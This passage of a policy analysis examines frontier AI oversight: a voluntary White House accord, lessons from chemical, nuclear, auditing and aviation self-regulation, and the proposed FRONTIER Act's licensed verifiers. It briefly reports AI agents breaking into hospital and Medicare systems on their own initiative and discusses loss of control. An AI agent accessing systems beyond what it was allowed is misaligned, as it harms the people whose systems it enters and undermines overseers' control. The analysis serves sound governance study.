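The main weakness is that auditors check whether controls work "as intended", but the accord sets no minimum for what a company should intend. If a developer planned to monitor its agents only during office hours, and did so reliably, an auditor could confirm that the controls worked even if an agent attacked a hospital at night. In the terms used for state laws, this is a compliance assessment without an adequacy assessment. The signatories may close part of the gap through the minimum internal standards they have promised for January, but each company would have helped to choose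 the standards it agreed to.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds the same flaw in OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law. Under the proposal, a developer would write its own framework, report on it and decide what to redact, and the yearly audit would test only whether the developer had followed the framework. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could check that the public version is complete, but the accord has no such arrangement.

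The fourth layer depends on directors who can stand up to a chief executive. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace the directors. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board committee can usefully make sure that bad news reaches the top of a company, but forcing a popular or controlling executive to act on it is much harder.

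### What "morally binding" leaves unenforceable

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it sets no penalty for breaking it. According to TechSpot, the accord also apparently lets companies choose their own evaluators and does not require them to publish the findings. Outsiders might therefore know that a company had hired an auditor but not what the auditor found. A company could also replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one without disclosing the change.

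Other laws could make the promises partly enforceable. A company that falsely told its customers it had passed an audit might face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission. If a company included the four layers in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for not following them. But neither law requires a company to include the layers, and a company could probably withdraw openly from the accord without breaking any law.

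The people closest to the accord disagree about how much it achieves. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the way to address the risks "is still under discussion". The accord's text allows both readings, since it says that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law and that the companies will carry them out whether or not anybody requires it.

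If Sacks is right, Congress can leave the subject alone as long as the companies hire their auditors. Amodei sees the accord as a trial of measures that a law should later make compulsory, and his company had already proposed such a law in June. OpenAI, another of the six signatories, likewise wrote in its blueprint that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments".

### What the companies have done since

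The accord originally contained no dates. The signatories agreed a timetable with the Super Intelligence Force 65 days later. The first deadline is 31 December, so nobody can yet judge whether they have kept their commitments.

The deadlines are in an odd order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for their internal controls. At first the auditors will have little to audit against, though they could help improve the draft standards. According to the White House statement printed in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This test is more useful than most because a model that broke into a hospital's systems would plainly fail it.

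Some companies had promised deeper access before the accord. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published eight days before it, discusses a commitment by several chief executives to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Such evaluators could study how staff use unreleased models, which an auditor with only a questionnaire or a finished product would miss. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns, none of which the accord guarantees. In October, Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's version of independent evaluation would provide meaningful oversight.

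Microsoft, which stayed out of the accord, published *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) in December. The paper describes AI development as a race "being run without rules" and calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Under its proposal, internal tests and independent assessment would continue, and outside scrutiny would increase with the risk. Microsoft sells AI and may expect to cope with such rules more easily than smaller firms. Even so, companies that stay out of voluntary agreements rarely ask for stricter, compulsory ones.

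### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried self-regulation long enough to show results. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes on pollution, accident prevention and communication with neighbours. During the programme's first decade, members assessed their own progress, with no compulsory outside inspection.

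Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using government records of toxic releases from more than 3,000 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each release by its toxicity and compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and line of business. They then examined whether plants owned by members improved faster.

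Members of the programme improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggest that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox concluded that firms could benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing the work, because it had no real penalties.

Members and non-members differed in many ways, which could have distorted that comparison. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of that decline.

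The same two economists reached a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Self-regulation likely worked better here because companies themselves had a lot to lose. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

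If the same holds for AI, voluntary measures should do more to stop thieves from copying a developer's weights than to stop the developer's agents from breaking into other people's computers. The accord concentrates on harm to outsiders, where the chemical industry's record is worse. The chemical association later required its members to get outside certification, and the accord's third layer is a step in that direction.

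### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry built a stronger system. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it.

About every two years INPO sends a team to each plant, usually for two weeks. Experienced staff from other companies join the team to watch operators at work, and they recognise shortcuts that a stranger might miss. The institute then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting but not with the public. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how much executives disliked getting a poor grade in front of their peers. The title refers to the danger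 that another serious accident anywhere could have closed every plant in the country.

Bad grades also cost operators money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers their property, requires membership of INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up both INPO and the insurer, and can fine an operator or shut a reactor.

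At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure helped to change the management only after the regulator had shut the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards.

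American reactors have become far more reliable since INPO's founding. They produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor a year to fewer than one. No American reactor has melted down since 1979. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined and the commission tightened its own rules in the same period. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, so the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is stronger than the evidence that INPO succeeded.

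INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. The hole had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the commission had caught it.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
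| Outside inspection | Not required | About every two years | Promised, with no finishing date |
| Rivals see the results | No | Yes, at chief executive level | Not promised |
| A bad result costs money | No | Higher insurance premiums | No |
| A regulator can step in | For breaches of pollution law | Yes, and it can shut a plant | Improvised federal powers |
| One firm's failure hurts the rest | Partly | Strongly | Partly |
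| Direct competition | Yes | Very little until the late 1990s | Intense |

The six frontier AI companies can watch each other more easily than hundreds of chemical firms could. The break-ins of 2026 also gave them a common interest, because people blamed the whole industry, not only the company responsible. But a serious accident at one developer could send its customers to the others, so AI companies depend less on each other's safety than nuclear operators did.

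The largest difference between the nuclear and AI industries is competition. For INPO's first two decades, most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without helping a rival. State regulators also usually let them charge customers for the cost of safety. AI developers race to release similar products to the same customers, and an inspector from a competitor might learn valuable secrets. Rivals that met regularly could also face antitrust problems if they agreed to delay releases.

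Competition does not necessarily ruin such a system once it exists. Several states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s, and many reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety at those plants did not get worse, and may have improved by some measures. An unsafe reactor often has to shut down, and it earns nothing while it is shut. But a frontier model can keep earning money while its agents cause trouble elsewhere, unless somebody has the power to switch it off.

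The signatories could copy several of INPO's features without a new law. They could show each other their auditors' full findings, publish a short version, and agree that a company with a serious unsolved problem will stop using the affected model. Neutral inspectors, licensed by the government, could protect trade secrets better than a rival's engineers. Insurers or large customers such as hospital chains could then demand a good report before signing a contract. But the companies can't give themselves a regulator with the legal power to intervene, and the management at Peach Bottom ignored its peers until a regulator intervened.

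## Licensed private verifiers and auditors

The White House Accord lets each AI company pick its own outside auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. Under several other proposals, a government would license private auditors, set the standard they apply, and withdraw the licence of any that did the job badly. American bills call a licensed auditor an independent verification organization (IVO).

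Supporters want to combine a regulator's authority with the pay and technical skill of private firms. The main doubt is whether an examiner will report bad news about the company that pays it. Researchers have studied that problem in other industries, once with a randomised trial.

### Regulatory markets

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislators and officials can't turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough. Industry bodies can, but then private companies decide how much risk the public should bear. Hadfield and Clark would divide the work as follows:

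1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome.
3. The law makes each company buy the services of a licensed regulator, which the company chooses.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations.
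5. The government audits the private regulators and can revoke their licences.

The government might allow AI agents no more than one unauthorised break-in per million hours of work. One private regulator might make its clients keep their agents off the internet, while another might build an AI system that watches them. Developers would choose the cheaper or more convenient method, and officials would count the break-ins. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, specifies that the government sets how well public goals must be achieved and private regulators compete only on cost and method.

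Judging a private regulator by its results works best for harm that happens often enough to count. If six developers operated for ten years without a catastrophe, the formula used earlier for failed tests would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 5% per developer. A private regulator could therefore be far too lax about catastrophes and still have a perfect record. Officials would have to judge its methods instead, which requires the technical expertise that governments lack.

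Clark's employer would be a customer in such a market. This is a reason to look closely at how customers choose their regulators, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Legal protection in return for certification

Hadfield and Clark would require companies to take part, whereas Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would let developers opt in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorised. If the body certifies that a developer meets a heightened standard of care, the developer gets protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of its models. The government could authorise any number of these bodies, which would compete with each other and with the existing system.

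Ball adds that, as a side benefit, a private body could pass safety research between rival developers, who may break antitrust law if they exchange it directly.

A voluntary system attracts only companies that value the legal protection it offers. A developer has little reason to join if it has few assets to lose in court or expects to win its cases. If the government revoked a certifier's licence, the certifier's clients would presumably lose their protection. That would give them some reason to avoid a lax certifier, but only if they expected officials to revoke its licence.

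California considered a similar plan in 2025. State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Developers could have used certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. Critics objected that victims would lose rights because of a judgment by a body the developer had chosen.

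Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, says that it developed and championed the independent verification model and that it takes no donations from corporations. In July 2026 it welcomed the first federal bill built on the model. The bill drops the legal protection for developers and makes verification compulsory for the largest ones.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

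Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also wants to put CAISI into law, wrote that bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of a discussion draft they had released in June, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision. The sponsors kept the part on frontier safety and dropped most of the rest.

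The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, divides companies into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a transparency report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year.
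- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed IVO.

The bill defines an incident more broadly than the three state laws do. It includes loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, even if nobody gets hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but an agent that breaks into a Medicare portal on its own initiative plausibly qualifies. If so, OpenAI would have had to tell the Commerce Department by 15 August, but it would still have had no duty to tell Australia.

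A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. The table shows how this affects developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold:

| Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 billion | Frontier developer | None |
| $60 million | $12 billion | Large | Yearly compliance audit |
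| $6 billion | $12 billion | Very large | Yearly audit and licensed IVO |
| $6 billion | $2 billion | Large | Yearly compliance audit |

A research laboratory that spends $12 billion of investors' money and sells nothing therefore falls outside both the top and middle tiers. So it needs no safety framework, auditor or registration, even if its internal model can break into every hospital in the country.

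King criticises this gap in the top tier and would put a company there if it met either test. That would include the laboratory, but also the company in the last row, which has large revenue and modest AI spending. The spending test alone would include the laboratory but not the other company.

The compute threshold has a similar defect. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could raise the threshold but not lower it. If more efficient training let developers build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, only Congress could bring those models back into the system. King would let the Under Secretary move the threshold in either direction and add models that score high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities.

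### What the auditors and verifiers would check

In the yearly compliance audit, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially followed its own framework, describes any material deviations and examines the developer's internal controls. The auditor needs proven competence but no licence. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result.

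In an adequacy assessment, the IVO judges whether the framework, the company's management and its safeguards are good enough. King points out that this takes far more work than the audit.

To get a licence, an IVO must prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, for example, the IVO ignores its plan, its methods become obsolete, or models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the IVO can keep its licence if it had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

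An IVO has access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and covers internal use as well as released models. It reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften the findings first. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that response is enough. If new evidence overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must report again within a week. It must tell the Commerce Secretary about any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

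These tight deadlines apply to paperwork. The bill does not itself require a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations or to withhold a model that the IVO considers inadequately protected. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when correction becomes compulsory, so the bill's effect depends heavily on an official who has not yet been appointed. The Commerce Secretary would choose that official without Senate confirmation. The bill provides no money for licensing, whereas the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to King.

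The standard for adequacy is also weaker than it looks, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Take the earlier example of a precaution that costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 0.5%. If people gain $20 million a day from the model, its benefits over a year are $7.3 billion. The expected harm without the precaution is $2 billion, so the developer could meet the standard without taking it. Yet the precaution would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm for $1 billion. A better standard would require developers to take every precaution that is worth its cost. The Under Secretary could partly fix this through the minimum requirements for frameworks, which the bill orders within 180 days.

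### Emergency orders, state laws and the bill's prospects

The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first, provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The maximum fine would be $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

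No court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period without a judge seeing the evidence. But the Secretary would have had to state the reasons, set out the conditions for lifting the order and inform Congress within three days. ARI's 72-hour limit would involve a court much sooner.

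The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out many improvised interventions. But a future secretary could cite possible use by foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick's letter did, and argue that the procedure did not apply.

States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Those states could argue that the word "new" spares laws already in force.

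This preemption is narrower than in the June draft, but it has no expiry date and is still broader than the federal duties. It protects every company that builds an AI model, including those below the compute threshold, which would have no duties under the bill. It would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish a federal framework, so the public could have less protection during that year than it has now.

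The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

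### Government examiners first

ARI wants private verifiers to arrive later and do less. Its plan for a federal law has three phases:

1. Government teams carry out all examinations.
2. For each kind of risk, the government and one accredited IVO both examine the developer, which chooses the IVO.
3. For each kind of risk, two IVOs examine the developer. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

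Examinations for each kind of risk would move to a later phase only after the regulator certified that there were enough qualified IVOs to examine that risk. Cybersecurity might reach the third phase while loss of control was still in the first. In every phase, the government would conduct some examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills and could check the private results.

ARI would let IVOs assess only compliance. It would never delegate the decision about whether a framework is adequate, because that decision also shapes what the next federal standards will require. The FRONTIER Act does almost the opposite. The government would set minimum requirements, but a private IVO chosen by the developer would decide whether the developer's safeguards were sufficient.

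Verifiers are in short supply, and the two plans also treat a shortage differently. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no independent private market for verification exists yet. A few organisations, such as METR, test frontier models, but testing is only part of an adequacy assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also says the market still has to be built, and proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly report on how many IVOs are licensed and whether they can meet demand.

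Under that bill, the duty to hire an IVO starts only after the Under Secretary has licensed one with capacity to take on a client, so it never starts if nobody qualifies. Under ARI's plan, government examiners would work from the start, even if a private market never developed.

King expects the bill to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and staff from government institutes. That is plausible, because private firms can pay more than the civil service. ARI's first phase would need many of the same people, and CAISI's budget is small. But a guaranteed government examination, even an understaffed one, is better than a private one that may not happen.

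The small number of developers also limits the market. ARI would cap the share of revenue that an IVO may receive from any one developer. If six companies reach the top tier and each hires one IVO, a 25% cap would leave room for only one IVO without other business, since it would need at least four clients. A 50% cap would leave room for three. ARI's third phase would create far more work, with 60 engagements (six developers, five kinds of risk and two IVOs for each), but it would also need far more qualified staff.

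### Why a paid examiner may be lenient

Suppose an independent verification organisation (IVO) has three clients, each worth $30 million in future profit. If it reports that one of them is unsafe, that client has a 50% chance of switching to a competitor, so an honest report costs the IVO $15 million on average. If it falsely reports that the client is safe and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $90 million. Honesty is therefore more profitable only when the chance of discovery is above one in six. If a recheck uncovers a false report half the time, officials would have to recheck more than a third of all reports to reach that level.

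If the government assigns the clients, the IVO no longer loses business by reporting a failure, so even a small chance of being caught is enough to deter it from hiding one. Assigning IVOs and rechecking their work should therefore be more effective together than separately.

Competition between examiners can make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues, examined more than 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, apparently because drivers could easily go elsewhere. Hadfield and Clark rely on competition to improve methods and cut costs. It may do both, but it also increases the pressure to be lenient when customers choose their examiner.

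Bond ratings provide evidence on whether private auditors' judgments depend on who pays them. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012) that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did between those years. After Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

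### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that has required some polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator for two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

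They divided 473 factories at random. The 240 in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- Auditors no longer found their own clients, because the researchers assigned them to factories at random.
- A central fund paid them a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
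- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those repeated measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

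The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, mostly because the worst polluters improved. The effect was moderate, but the trial changed only how auditors worked and added no new limits or fines for factories.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported accurately when the researchers assigned and paid them, but kept skewing readings in favor of factories that hired them directly. The difference therefore came from incentives rather than from better auditors joining the trial. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

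The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. It also doesn't show that more inspection always helps. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports on a separate experiment in Gujarat that more than doubled a factory's chance of receiving an official inspection. Average pollution did not fall significantly, partly because the extra visits rarely found the extreme polluters that the regulator was willing to punish.

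The results apply to AI most easily for compliance assessments. A second team can rerun a test of whether a developer's alarm goes off when an agent probes a hospital's server, just as it can repeat a chimney measurement. The adequacy of a safety framework can't be remeasured this way. Two honest experts may disagree about it, so a recheck can't easily distinguish a lenient examiner from one who sincerely thinks the risk is low. This supports ARI's decision to let private bodies check compliance but not adequacy.

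### Boeing's delegated certification

American aircraft certification went further than any of the AI proposals by letting a manufacturer's own employees act for the regulator. About 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while Boeing paid them and managed their careers. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw their work.

Early in the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. MCAS contributed to both crashes that led regulators to ground the aircraft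 in 2019.

The House transportation committee's final report, also from 2020, shows how the system failed. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay the company believed could be catastrophic. Four of the employees with FAA authority knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with this authority said they had felt undue pressure.

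In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more FAA employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation, but in 2020 it required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for the agency and barred company managers from interfering with those employees' work.

An IVO's staff would not work for the developer, so they should feel less pressure than Boeing's employees did. The FAA also delegated so much that its own staff no longer understood an important part of the aircraft, and that mistake is harder to avoid. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive reports from IVOs but have no testing team. She or he could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but a licensed IVO would carry it out. ARI's permanent share of government examinations addresses this weakness.

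### Enron's auditor and the board that followed

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest global accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron for 16 years. In 2000 it earned $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client. They kept it, and the meeting notes mention that fees could reach $100 million a year. Enron went bankrupt that December, after hiding debts for years without an effective challenge from Andersen.

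Arthur Andersen stood to lose a valuable reputation and its licences, and it faced lawsuits over bad audits, but those threats were not enough to prevent the failures that preceded its collapse in 2002. The collapse left only four firms able to audit the largest companies, which gave regulators more reason to hesitate before shutting down another. In a market with two or three independent verification organisations (IVOs), a threat to revoke a licence would be even less believable.

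In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Every year the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects most smaller ones at least every three years. Fees from public companies pay for most of its work, so it does not depend on the auditors. The same law bars auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and makes the lead partner on each audit rotate after five years. It also has independent directors choose the auditor instead of managers, though the company still pays for the audit.

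Inspections appear to improve audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that let the American board inspect them with auditors in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. This supports the same conclusion as the Gujarat trial, but the evidence is weaker because the countries differ in other ways.

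Many audits are still poor. The board found serious deficiencies in 46% of those it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024, although it picks many of them because they look risky. Auditors can also cheat if they know what inspectors will check. KPMG, one of the four remaining large firms, hired people from the board who brought confidential lists of planned inspections, and the firm revised its work on some of the listed audits. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator would therefore need to keep its choice of rechecks secret and limit how soon its staff could join an IVO.

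### Which safeguards the two designs include

The safeguards with the strongest evidence are assigning examiners, paying them through a fund and randomly rechecking their work, although the Gujarat trial tested these only in combination. The evidence for other safeguards comes mainly from single disasters or from reasoning about incentives.

| Safeguard | Evidence | FRONTIER Act | ARI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
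| Somebody else assigns the examiner | Randomised trial, as part of a package | No | For one of two IVOs in the third phase |
| A common fund pays the examiner | Same trial; bond ratings | No | Yes |
| Rechecks of the examiner's work | Same trial; audit inspections | Allowed but not required | Yes |
| Higher pay for accurate findings | Same trial, second year only | No | No |
| Government keeps its own examiners | 737 MAX | No | Yes |
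| Cap on revenue from one client | Enron shows the danger; no direct test | No | Yes |
| Rotation of examiners | Limited | No | Yes |
| Examiner pays for negligence | Weak; it did not restrain Andersen | No, with few exceptions | Increasingly, as IVOs take over |

The last row shows a serious disagreement over liability. The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. ARI would accept limited protection while government examiners did the main work, but would remove it when the public came to depend on the IVOs. Without protection, a small non-profit might refuse to examine a model that could cause a $100 billion disaster. But an IVO with $50 million could not pay for such a disaster, so liability would add only a modest incentive, and rechecks are likely to matter more.

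ARI's plan includes most of the safeguards supported by evidence, but it leaves a gap in its second phase, when the developer would choose the only private examiner and the pressure to be lenient would return. The parallel government examination should limit the effect, because any marked difference between the two results would prompt a review, and the IVO might lose its accreditation.

The FRONTIER Act could be brought closer to the Gujarat system without being completely rewritten. It already requires the Under Secretary to make rules on conflicts of interest, and those might direct fees through a common fund. The power to order repeat assessments could be used for a programme of random rechecks if Congress funded it. Assigning the IVOs would be harder because, under the bill, the developer "shall retain" one, and Congress would probably have to change those words.
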